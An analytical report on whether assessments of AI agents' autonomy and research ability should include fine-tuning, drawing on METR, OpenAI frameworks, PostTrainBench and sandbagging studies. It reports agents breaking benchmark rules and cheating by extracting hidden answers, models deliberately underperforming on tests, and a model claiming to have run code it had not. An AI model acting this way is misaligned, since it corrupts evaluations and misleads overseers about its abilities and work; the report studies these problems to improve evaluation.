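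In another run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote that it was not allowed to use OpenAI's API to generate training data, but did so about four and a half hours later. Rank and colleagues think the restriction was probably no longer in its context.

They also argue that more capable agents seem better at finding ways to cheat, since Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most violations. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no violations, so the pattern isn't consistent.

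### Newer scores and trained agents

Scores have since passed 30. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists official results from version 1.1 of the benchmark, which its developers changed to make cheating harder. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 33.8 and Kimi K3 scores 32.0. On one of the four base models, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 44.8 for the version made by the base model's own developer.

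Gao and colleagues also trained agents for machine-learning research. They built 281 tasks from research papers and an evaluation platform, and had stronger models attempt them. They kept 324 sessions that used sound methods and improved the target model, then fine-tuned two Qwen models on those sessions.

| PostTrainBench, before → after | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 7.7 → 16.5 | 13.1 → 30.0 |
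| Settings with a completed training run, of 28 | 10 → 24 | 15 → 28 |
| Settings where the final model improved, of 28 | 1 → 15 | 11 → 26 |
| Share of training rounds that helped | 2 of 13 → 29 of 247 | 17 of 68 → 61 of 175 |

Fine-tuning most clearly taught the agents to finish a training run. The smaller model's rounds were no more likely to help after fine-tuning, so it doesn't seem to have become better at choosing experiments. The larger model's success rate per round rose from 25% to 35%, but that difference could be due to chance.

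The larger model slightly outscored GPT-5.5 (27.8) in the same set-up, although GPT-5.5 ran at medium reasoning effort. Gao and colleagues had also downloaded useful datasets in advance, including resources that other agents had used in published runs, so the agents had less to discover. The training tasks closely resemble the benchmark, and the paper doesn't describe removing the seven target benchmarks from them.

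Scores depended heavily on which sessions the researchers selected. A shorter version of the benchmark measures how much of the gap to the developers' version an agent closes. The larger model's score on it rose from 5.8% to 53.3%, but reached only 30.7% when the researchers selected sessions by method alone and 26.1% when they selected by outcome alone.

### Cheaper elicitation

If agents can do fine-tuning, an evaluator needs less specialist labour to find out what a model could do after further training. Rank and colleagues estimate processor costs of up to $30 per trained model. Fees for Claude Opus 4.6 added $600 to $750, which seems to cover all 28 settings, or about $25 each. An evaluator, or anyone else who has a model's weights, could therefore try several recipes for a few hundred dollars. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that an open model of moderate size can do the fine-tuning.

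However, PostTrainBench doesn't show that agents can carry out agentic fine-tuning. Most of its target tasks need only a single reply, and its models are small. Training a software agent also requires environments and attempts that have been checked. Agents built the environments for OpenSWE, but people designed that process.

The resulting score could also mislead an evaluator. It would overstate the model's ability if the agent trained the model on the test questions, and it would miss any latent ability if the agent's training script never ran. New test questions would expose the first problem. To check for the second, the evaluator could first have the agent fine-tune a model whose latent ability is already known.

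### Competition engineering and open-ended research

The claims that small trained models match much larger ones on MLE-bench are based on competition-style engineering tasks, where the organisers have already chosen the question, collected the data and decided how to measure success. PostTrainBench leaves more to the agent, which has to find data and choose a method, but the target is still a fixed score.

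Two studies come somewhat closer to research. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) trains agents in automatically generated research environments and tests them on MLGym, another collection of machine-learning tasks. Training on trajectories from Qwen3-32B improved the overall score by 3.0% for an 8-billion-parameter model and 3.2% for a 14-billion-parameter one, but results were uneven across tasks.

In *Large Discovery Models* (2026), an agent repeatedly edits a program that trains a small language model, and each version gets the same training budget. After 80 rounds, a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B had reduced the small model's error to 0.9788 bits per byte of text, compared with 0.9825 for Qwen3.5-9B without fine-tuning, when both reasoned before acting. The agent has to interpret earlier results and recognise when an approach has stopped working, but its only goal is to lower this error.

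None of these results shows that fine-tuning helps an agent choose a worthwhile research question or judge whether a surprising finding is real. RE-Bench scores from before and after training would be better evidence than more Kaggle medals, because RE-Bench tasks are open-ended and have human results for comparison.

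## How do autonomy assessments treat fine-tuning today?

In its 2024 guidelines, METR tells evaluators to fine-tune a model before judging how well it can work on its own. In recent evaluations, METR has tested models as developers supplied them and tried different scaffolds to check that it wasn't missing much capability. OpenAI's policy calls for fine-tuning when the company plans to release a model's weights. OpenAI followed this policy in 2025 for its open-weight model gpt-oss, but only in biology and cybersecurity. It left out AI research because it thought the model was far from a dangerous level and that a little more training wouldn't change that.

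### METR's guidelines

At a minimum, METR says evaluators should do basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent, and should provide the best scaffold available. The resulting agent should be no worse at these basics than earlier generations of models. If there are several fine-tuned versions, evaluators should use the best-performing one.

The evaluator then runs the agent on a set of development tasks, looks for the main causes of failure and tries to remove them by training the model or improving the scaffold. The evaluator can stop after dealing with all the major types of failure, or with the top five if new types keep appearing. The agent attempts the test tasks only after this process ends. The effect of a test failure on the score depends on which of METR's three categories the failure belongs to.

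| Type of failure | Example | Treatment on the test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent submits unchecked work with plenty of budget left | Count the run as a success, correct the error and continue, or fix the cause and run the task again |
| Tradeoff | The agent uses one tool too often | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development tasks and count what remains as failure |
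| Real | The agent reasons wrongly about a technical concept | Try to fix it on the development tasks and count what remains as failure |

Suppose an agent repairs `parse_duration` correctly but then waits for someone to approve the patch, and the run ends without a submission. METR lists waiting for approval as a spurious failure, so the evaluator can give the agent credit without any training. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators can make corrections by hand instead of fine-tuning when the problem is format or habit, but when the problem is a gap in knowledge or poor reasoning, only improvement on the development tasks can raise the score.

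METR gives some tests for whether a failure of habit is spurious. An attentive person with no expertise in the task should be able to spot and correct it, and it should recur, mostly in the same direction. An agent that always expects tasks to be easier than they are would qualify, but one that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates the effort an approach will take has a real weakness. METR also counts refusals as spurious.

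METR also considered developers' incentives. A model trained as a helpful assistant is poorly prepared for long tasks without a user, so a developer that wanted a low score could skip the elicitation. METR therefore suggests that outsiders either do the elicitation or review the developer's work, for example by reading transcripts of failed runs. The evaluators should declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. They could also test the whole procedure on a password-locked model, whose final score should be the same as without the lock.

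METR describes the procedure as labour-intensive and the whole collection of 2024 resources as an early working draft.

### Adding a safety margin

The example protocol that METR (2024) published with the guidelines would take a small team about a month and a few million dollars. It sorts tasks into seven levels by the time they take a person, from a few minutes to more than a working week, with each level covering tasks four times as long as the one before. The agent's average success rates at the seven levels, s₀ to s₆, give a horizon H in hours:

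L = s₀ + s₁ + … + s₆

H = 4^L / 60

In one of METR's examples, an agent has success rates of 1, 0.94, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 at the first five levels and never succeeds at the last two. These rates add up to 3.34, which gives a horizon of about 1.7 hours.

The evaluator should then adjust this score for possible later improvements, such as several months of further elicitation or a larger training run. If the developer is going to release the weights, the adjustment should include fine-tuning that others might do. Suppose such fine-tuning would raise the agent's success rate from 0.5 to 0.7 on tasks that take a few hours and from 0.1 to 0.4 on tasks that take a day. The sum of the success rates would rise by 0.5, or half a level. A gain of that size doubles the horizon from any starting point, in this case to about 3.4 hours.

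METR didn't recommend a size for the adjustment. It referred to its rough measurements on GPT-4 and proposed further experiments on how the horizon grows with elicitation effort. In the meantime, it offered a deliberately low threshold of one hour. If the measured horizon was below that, METR thought it unlikely that deploying the model, or training a successor with up to four times the effective compute, would carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. The low threshold leaves room for gains from fine-tuning, so the evaluator doesn't need to know exactly how large they would be.

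METR also considers a month of unsuccessful elicitation by a developer's own team to be moderately good evidence that nobody else could greatly improve the model without a large effort. But the team might miss a simple trick, and general progress with agents could later make the same improvement much easier, as it did for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

### METR's recent evaluations

METR now reports a "time horizon", the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. It estimates this by fitting a curve to the results on individual tasks, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from the 2024 formula.

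Most of the measurements use one of two scaffolds, the simple ReAct loop or Triframe. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. METR hasn't optimised either scaffold for a particular family of models, so it may underestimate models that work best in their developers' own products.

In February, METR (2026) compared its scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. It resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Raising the token limit for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the preliminary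 result.

The transcripts contained some of the habits that evaluators are meant to remove under the 2024 guidelines. GPT-5 often ended its runs in Codex with a short report to a user who didn't exist, sometimes offering to commit the changes. Opus 4.5 once noticed at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. METR thought that more prompting, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might make them moderately better.

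This comparison is good evidence that the choice of scaffold made little difference for those two models. It can't show what training would have added, because METR changed the models' scaffolds but not their weights.

METR's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max lists four ways the evaluation might have badly underestimated the model: the test suite could be too easy, the penalty for cheating could be unfair, another scaffold could work better, or the model could be hiding its abilities. METR checked all four, but none of the checks involved training the model. In the scaffold check, the model's estimated time horizon was under an hour in Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold. The two sets of tasks differed slightly, so the comparison is approximate.

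METR also relied on OpenAI's assurances that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically, and that it hadn't artificially suppressed relevant abilities. METR didn't verify these assurances independently. Relying on them requires much less of a developer than the 2024 procedure, because a developer that has never looked for a better technique can truthfully say it knows of none.

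METR was also more cautious about raising the score to account for broken tasks. It found seven tasks that were ambiguous or relied on tools the agent didn't have. Leaving them out raised the time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, but METR kept the original estimate as its main result. It pointed out that reviewing only failed runs biases the correction upwards, since some successes may be undeserved too.

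To add a safety margin, METR extended the trend in the time horizons of OpenAI's models six months ahead. It estimated a range of plausible growth rates, allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had an equally capable model before the public release, and took a value near the top of the range. This gave a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured one. METR believed that most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours. It judged that even a model with a 20-hour horizon would not be capable enough to speed up AI research tenfold, or to acquire and defend the computers it needed to run independently.

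This margin partly allows for fine-tuning, because each new OpenAI model includes the company's latest training and the trend captures the combined effect. But the trend also reflects larger models and other advances, so it doesn't show how much further agentic training would add to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max itself. METR's projection assumes no major algorithmic breakthrough or exceptionally large increase in compute. For its assumptions, METR also drew on confidential information from OpenAI that outsiders can't check.

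In June, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest flagship model. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, along with the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex. METR describes no fine-tuning of the model. It could reasonably have considered the basic training in its guidelines unnecessary, since a finished OpenAI model already follows instructions and uses tools. However, the guidelines also advise training on the failures that appear in development tasks, and METR does not report doing this.

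GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in ReAct. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it counted such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
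| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. If the treatment of cheating alone can change the result more than twentyfold, even a large gain from fine-tuning would be hard to measure on the same tasks. Fine-tuning might also make the cheating worse.

METR therefore relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. METR did the evaluation under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR understood this review to be a check for confidential material and changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

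### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which dangerous abilities the company measures before it deploys a model. Version 2 has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches High in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. Critical means fully automated AI research, or a sustained fivefold increase in the speed of progress.

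Under OpenAI's framework, evaluations should approximate everything an adversary could get out of the model. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, using the most capable settings and the best scaffolds available. It adjusts the effort to the access people will have, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what to do if it plans to release the weights. The framework doesn't call for fine-tuning a model that stays behind an API, though it doesn't rule it out.

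This guidance applies to the tracked categories in general, but its wording is about people who try to misuse a model, which fits biology and cybersecurity better than self-improvement. The people most likely to use a model to speed up OpenAI's research are OpenAI's own staff, who can fine-tune it whether or not the company releases the weights.

OpenAI gives other forms of autonomy less attention in its framework. In the beta version, it tracked "model autonomy" as a single category and noted that fine-tuning might better elicit a model's capabilities. In Version 2, it moved two parts of that category, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication, to a list of "Research Categories", where it is still working out the threats and how to measure them. These abilities therefore have no threshold that a fine-tuned model could cross. Deliberate underperformance on tests is on the same list,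 and OpenAI plans either to find an elicitation method that overcomes it or to assume a cautious upper bound.

OpenAI also treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because scaffolds and techniques keep improving, and it plans to reassess its evaluations as they improve. If the company begins letting customers fine-tune an existing model, or releases the model's weights, it has to consider whether the earlier assessment still applies. A fine-tuned version of a model that was below High ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in ability.

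OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) includes loss of control among its risk tiers, alongside cyber offence, harmful manipulation and weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI (2026) says the framework explains how the company's practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for OpenAI's internal decisions. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the three GPT-5.6 models count as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but none reaches High in self-improvement.

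The rules may soon change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber tests.

### The worst-case study of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests, but refusal rates are weak evidence of what someone could do with the weights after training the model further. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore trained the larger version, with 120 billion parameters, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

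The assumed attacker had good technical knowledge, data on the dangerous subject and perhaps millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but not the means to build such a model from scratch. The main method was reinforcement learning with the same software that OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. All the trained versions complied with requests that the released model would refuse.

For biology, the model learned to use a web browser as it reasoned. Wallace and colleagues compared the trained model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the High threshold. Training raised scores substantially on many of the tests, mostly because the model no longer refused and could look things up. The trained model did slightly better than o3 on one internal test and worse on the others. On a set of external tests,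 it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even after extra training data for that task.

The cybersecurity training is closer to the agentic fine-tuning of software agents. The model used a terminal and a browser to work on 264 "capture the flag" hacking exercises, in which the solver has to find a hidden string. The researchers blocked websites that contained the solutions. They reserved a set of professional-level exercises for the final test and used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training.

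The score on the professional exercises rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where an agent must carry out a long series of steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Imitating successful attempts by a precursor of o3 didn't help either. Having the model choose the best of several actions at each step helped only slightly, and none of the additional methods added more than four points.

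Even after training, the agent didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing helped in only 4%. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses as an agent. It wasted time on slow commands, made errors in its tool calls and gave up on promising approaches too early. Wallace and colleagues weren't surprised that the training made so little difference, because gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent.

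The model solved more exercises when it had repeated attempts. The researchers estimated from a fitted curve that it would solve 75% of the professional exercises at least once in 367 attempts. An attacker searching public code for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded the model didn't reach High in either area even after this training. OpenAI also found that, on most of the biology tests, some other open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. These results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

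Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open models without giving those models the same training. They acknowledge that this understates what the other models could do in the worst case, so the true advantage of gpt-oss is probably smaller than the difference in scores. They also warn that their training sets were small and their scaffolds simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did.

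OpenAI ran no such experiment on self-improvement. Wallace and colleagues give two reasons: the model wasn't close to High in that category, and a modest amount of further training was unlikely to raise these agentic abilities much. The cybersecurity result gives some support to the second reason, since performance there also depended on general skill as an agent and hardly improved. But 264 exercises is very little data for reinforcement learning, and He, Zhang and colleagues used more than twenty times as many tasks to get their large gain with Qwen3.5-9B.

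## Should autonomy and AI research assessments include agentic fine-tuning?

An assessment should include agentic fine-tuning if someone could realistically train the model later and the result could change a decision about it. Both conditions usually hold when a developer plans to release a capable model's weights. For a closed model, the answer depends on who could get access to training and how close the model is to a threshold. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues thought it highly unlikely that casual users without fine-tuning access could build an agent from GPT-4 or Claude that came close to replicating on its own. For such users, an assessment with good prompts and tools may be enough. They added that their tests did not establish an upper limit on what agents built from fine-tuned models could do.

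### Who could train the model

The developer can train a model far more than anyone else can, and often keeps training it between assessments. Kinniment and colleagues compared an early version of GPT-4 with the released version, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless. The released version completed a few more of their 12 tasks, although OpenAI had not aimed the training at autonomy. The early version also had a much shorter context window, which may explain part of the difference.

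The developer's own training matters most for AI research ability, because the developer's staff would be the main users. But an outside evaluator cannot reproduce a training run with hundreds of thousands of tasks. Testing the developer's best internal version, and repeating the assessment after substantial further training, would cover this case better.

Anyone can train a model with open weights for as long as they like, using teacher models and datasets that did not exist when the developer released it. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how much they could improve an agent built on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with eight hours on one H100 processor, no stronger model and no outside data. The agent's success rate on InterCode CTF, a set of hacking exercises written for high-school students, rose by more than 40% relative to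 its starting value.

That figure doesn't isolate the effect of training. The researchers studied five ways to improve an agent: training on its own successes, repeated attempts, longer attempts, better prompts and a better workflow. The test also had only 36 tasks. Still, an assessment of the unmodified agent would have missed the gain, whatever its source. Training is especially relevant where an attacker has only one chance, for example because a system locks accounts after a few failures. Repeated attempts are of little use there, but the attacker can still train the agent beforehand.

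Anyone who steals closed weights can use the same methods. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that supervised fine-tuning already brings out hidden abilities for anyone with access to the weights. There would be fewer thieves than users of an open model, but they might have much larger budgets. Developers use these assessments to decide how much security a model needs, so an assessment that assumes good security will prevent theft is circular. Kinniment and colleagues likewise defined their threshold for autonomous replication so that it would still be useful if someone leaked or stole the weights.

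Customers can also train some models through a paid service without seeing the weights. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenAI's service and Tinker. The provider may limit the method, the data or the number of parameters that change, and can refuse a customer. This is the easiest case to assess, because an evaluator can use the same service under the same limits. An assessment that doesn't include this fine-tuning would miss any ability that training on a few examples can bring out.

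Wei, Stroebl and colleagues also give a legal reason to consider later training. US liability law may require developers to consider foreseeable modifications. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, would have covered versions of a model that others had fine-tuned within a set compute limit.

Formatting failures are a weaker reason to fine-tune. In one of Kinniment and colleagues' runs, the agent was looking for a company's new employees, issued an invalid command and gave up. A tolerant parser or constrained decoding might have prevented this without training, so evaluators should try those first.

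### Password-locked models

Training may also expose an ability that a model has but doesn't show. Natural examples are hard to study because nobody knows in advance what the model can do. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* therefore hid abilities on purpose. It trained each model to imitate a strong model's answers if the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers if it did not. It then tried to recover the full performance without the password. The locked model's score with the password showed how much there was to recover.

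The table shows what happened when they trained the locked models on good demonstrations.

| Task | Problems | Locked model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek, 7B | One demonstration often recovered most of the ability |
| Mathematics | 12,500 | DeepSeek, 7B | One demonstration often recovered most of the ability |
| Explaining faults in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek, 7B | A few demonstrations helped, but a large gap remained |
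| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral, 7B | Recovery took a few hundred demonstrations |

A worked solution probably gives a model more information about the expected behaviour than a single letter does, which would explain why the multiple-choice task needed more examples. Training on one part of a task often unlocked the rest. For example, demonstrations from one area of mathematics restored performance in the others, even when each area had its own password.

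Training also failed in several ways. Demonstrations from a weak model, Llama 7B, raised the locked models above Llama's level but well short of their full ability. The researchers point out that this weakens one of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. On the fault-explanation task, the reference answers were good, but the locked model seems to have had trouble imitating them. Demonstrations from subjects other than the locked ones were also not very effective.

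The researchers then tried reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers without using good demonstrations. In one method, the model went through 50 rounds of writing 640 answers and training on the best 64. This recovered most of the locked model's ability to write code and explain faults, but much less of its ability in mathematics. The weak model it imitated was so bad at mathematics that there were few correct answers to reward. Reinforcement learning recovered nothing when the locked model produced random text.

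These failures matter for assessments of autonomy because a model better than any available teacher may have no good demonstrations to learn from, and it may succeed too rarely on a day-long task for reinforcement learning to work. None of the five tasks in the study involved tools or a scaffold.

The study may also make hidden abilities look easier to recover than they usually are. Most of the locks hiding these abilities were added by fine-tuning, and more fine-tuning may easily undo them. In a toy test with 18-million-parameter models, a lock present from the start of training took two to four times as many demonstrations to remove as one added later. The researchers also deliberately excluded abilities that only extensive training could teach.

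### Selective underperformance

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls supervised fine-tuning the most widely used way to recover abilities from models that underperform. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic tested it under more realistic conditions in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and a second team had to find out which. The second team judged only one of the five models correctly before it could train them, and two after.

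Training was much better at restoring performance than at identifying which models had been holding back. Fine-tuning each model on a single correct solution to a task from the test brought the two underperforming models up to at least the level they reached when given their passwords. But it also raised the scores of some models that hadn't been holding back by 10 percentage points or more, so a large gain didn't prove that a model had been underperforming on purpose.

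One of the two models, Oak, underperformed only on InterCode CTF. Training it on other kinds of task barely improved its score there, but training on a single hacking demonstration raised it by about 35 points. The researchers discovered this only after the game, because the investigators hadn't had time to set up training for tasks with tools. This check is therefore hardest to do on agent tasks, and an evaluator who trains only on unrelated tasks could miss a model that underperforms selectively.

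The choice of training method also matters. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that reinforcement learning can fail to recover abilities from models trained to underperform, while supervised training on honest examples succeeded.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) describes a check that takes fewer resources than fine-tuning. The method changes a model's internal activity to resemble its activity when it performs honestly, without changing its weights. On multiple-choice questions, this recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden performance in eleven password-locked models. The method needs access to the model's internals and some examples of honest performance, which an evaluator may not have. It also failed on models with a different kind of lock that is harder to undo.

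### Revealing or teaching

Training may raise a score by teaching the model something new. Oak gained about 35 points from one demonstration but only 13 when given its password, so much of the gain probably didn't come from removing the lock. Donoway and colleagues point out that accuracy and the number of training examples don't cleanly separate elicitation from teaching.

For open weights and theft, this objection mostly fails. If an attacker can raise the score by 35 points with one demonstration, the risk is the same whether the ability was hidden or new. The assessment's relevance depends on whether the evaluator used about as much data, skill and computing power as the attacker would have. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, similarly treats part of the problem as a comparison of labour and skills.

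The objection is much stronger if the evaluator wants to know whether a model has hidden behaviours. Kane and colleagues have a possible test for these. They train only a small part of an adapter, a set of extra parameters that modifies a model, because an existing behaviour should appear with less training than a new one. For example, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Training 5% of the adapter's parameters produced this behaviour at 64% of the level that full training reached. The same procedure produced neither of two behaviours that an earlier search hadn't found in the model (recommending hard drugs and lashing out at the user). Training all the parameters removed this difference between the behaviours.

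A similar test might separate hidden abilities from new ones, but Kane and colleagues studied only behaviours the models were already capable of. They also didn't compare their method with others in a realistic audit. At present, an evaluator who sees a large gain can't reliably tell whether the model was hiding the ability.

### Lower scores and contaminated tests

Training can also lower scores, as it did for several models on the games Maze and Wordle. Taylor and colleagues found that training models not to refuse harmful requests reduced performance on most of their tests. The evaluator should therefore keep the original model's score and use whichever is higher, that score or the trained model's. Trying many trained versions and reporting the best test score would exaggerate the model's ability, so the evaluator should choose among versions using their scores on separate development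 tasks.

Contamination is harder to avoid. In Taylor and colleagues' study, one demonstration of noughts and crosses brought most models close to a perfect score. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every game by repeating the moves it had seen. The researchers also used the evaluation score to decide when to stop training, which could exaggerate the gains.

Training on unrelated tasks would avoid contamination but could miss a model like Oak. A reasonable compromise is to divide each kind of task into training tasks and test tasks, so that the demonstrations cover every kind of ability in the test without revealing any test answers. But long tasks are expensive to write, and using a third of them for training leaves fewer for the test.

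### Cost and small gains

Training an open model of moderate size can be inexpensive. *SERA* reports spending about $2,000 on data and training for a 32-billion-parameter agent, compared with the few million dollars METR estimated in 2024 for its whole example protocol. Agents that do post-training themselves may also reduce the work.

The cost objection is stronger for the largest models and for AI research tasks, where a single attempt can take many hours. Redwood Research points out that prompting is convenient because evaluators can test many abilities with one model that doesn't refuse requests. Fine-tuning for specific dangerous tasks may require separate data and a separate training run for each task. Outside evaluators can't train a closed model unless the developer gives them access.

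Another objection is that training may add little to a model that its developer has already trained as an agent, as OpenAI found with gpt-oss on hacking exercises. A small gain would be useful evidence if the evaluator knew that the training method worked. METR suggests testing the method on a password-locked copy of the model, which would detect a broken training run but would not show that the method can teach a new skill. Even if the method passed this test, a small gain would be only moderate evidence that nobody else could do better.

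### A possible protocol

The following protocol combines these answers.

1. Run the original model on development tasks, read the failed attempts and sort the failures by cause.
2. Fix format errors without training and use the same fixes for every later score.
3. Divide each kind of task into training and test tasks before anyone trains the model.
4. Train on a few demonstrations of each kind of task and test the result, then train on a larger set in at least two scaffolds.
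5. Apply the same training to a password-locked copy to check that it works.
6. Test the original and trained models in the training scaffolds and in one that the training didn't use.
7. Report both models' scores, the surviving share, the teacher, the staff time and the compute.

The few demonstrations in step 4 are meant to expose selective underperformance, while the larger set is used to estimate what a later user could achieve. Training on two scaffolds makes the model less likely to learn only one set of tool names, and testing it on an unfamiliar scaffold checks whether it did.

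Suppose a developer will introduce strict security measures if a model can complete half of a set of AI research tasks, each of which takes a person about a day. The evaluators have 300 tasks of ten kinds. They use 100 for development and training and 200 for the test. The model, which we'll call Kestrel, gets these scores on the test tasks:

| Version of Kestrel | Scaffold A (training) | Scaffold B (training) | Scaffold C (unfamiliar) |
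|---|---|---|---|
| As supplied | 34% | 31% | 30% |
| With format fixes | 40% | 39% | 38% |
| With format fixes and training | 54% | 52% | 47% |

Training adds an average of 13.5 points in scaffolds A and B and 9 points in scaffold C, so 67% of the gain (9/13.5) remains in scaffold C. Comparing the trained model with the model as supplied would have overstated the gain from training by 6 to 8 points, because it would have included the gain from the format fixes.

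With 200 tasks, each score has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. If the evaluators had not fine-tuned Kestrel, they would have concluded with some confidence that it was below the 50% threshold. The fine-tuned model's best score, 54%, is above the threshold, although the true figure could be as low as 47%. The developer therefore needs to decide before the test how to treat a result this close to the threshold.

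The best score matters more here than the score in the unfamiliar scaffold, because someone who trains Kestrel can also choose the scaffold and would use the one where it works best. The 47% in scaffold C shows how much of the gain might carry over if users later move to other tools.

In step 4, one demonstration raises the score on one kind of task from 3 to 8 out of 20, while scores on the other kinds barely change. Kestrel may have underperformed on the tasks that improved, or the demonstration may have revealed a shortcut that works on all tasks of that kind. To find out, the evaluators would have to read the attempts and give a harmless model the same demonstration to see whether it improves as much.

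The training took 3,000 processor-hours. Runs with a quarter and half of that compute reached 44% and 49% in scaffold A, so each doubling added about 5 points. A thief with 12,000 processor-hours, four times as much, could reach about 64% if the trend continued, which it might not.

The conclusion depends on who has access:

- For users who can only send prompts, the relevant score is 40%, below the threshold.
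- For customers of a fine-tuning service, the evaluators repeat the training through the service and get 44%. This is probably below the threshold, but the margin of error includes it.
- For anyone with the weights, 54% is the minimum reasonable estimate, and a large budget could take the model further.
- For the developer, none of these figures is an upper limit, so it has to test its own later versions.

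The developer should therefore not release the weights under its ordinary rules, and should protect them as if Kestrel had crossed the threshold.

### Training or a fixed safety margin

Instead of fine-tuning the model, an evaluator can add a fixed safety margin to its original score and compare the total with the threshold. This costs much less, needs no access to the weights, and can't contaminate the test. The margin can also allow for future scaffolds and teachers, which no training run today can include. METR's projection for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, about five times the measured time horizon, is a more elaborate version of the same idea.

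But a single margin doesn't suit every model. Suppose another invented model, Osprey, scores 40% as supplied, 42% with format fixes and 44% after the same training as Kestrel. If evaluators add a margin of 10 points to the scores with format fixes, Osprey gets 52% and Kestrel gets 50%. This overestimates Osprey by 8 points and underestimates Kestrel by 4, so Osprey looks more capable even though Kestrel does much better after training. If the evaluators add the margin without making the format fixes, Kestrel gets only 44% and appears safe.

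It's also unclear how large the margin should be. Outside training raised recent models' scores in software repair by up to about 15 points, but it raised one model's score on Kaggle competitions by almost 35. If evaluators used a margin of 35 points for AI research, any model that scored 15% or more would reach Kestrel's 50% threshold. Results from ordinary models also can't show how much ability a deliberately underperforming model is hiding.

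A margin set by someone else is useful when the developer does the assessment, because a developer that wanted a low score could train its model badly but couldn't shrink the margin. The password-locked control makes poor training easier to detect, and a minimum margin would limit the damage if nobody detected it.

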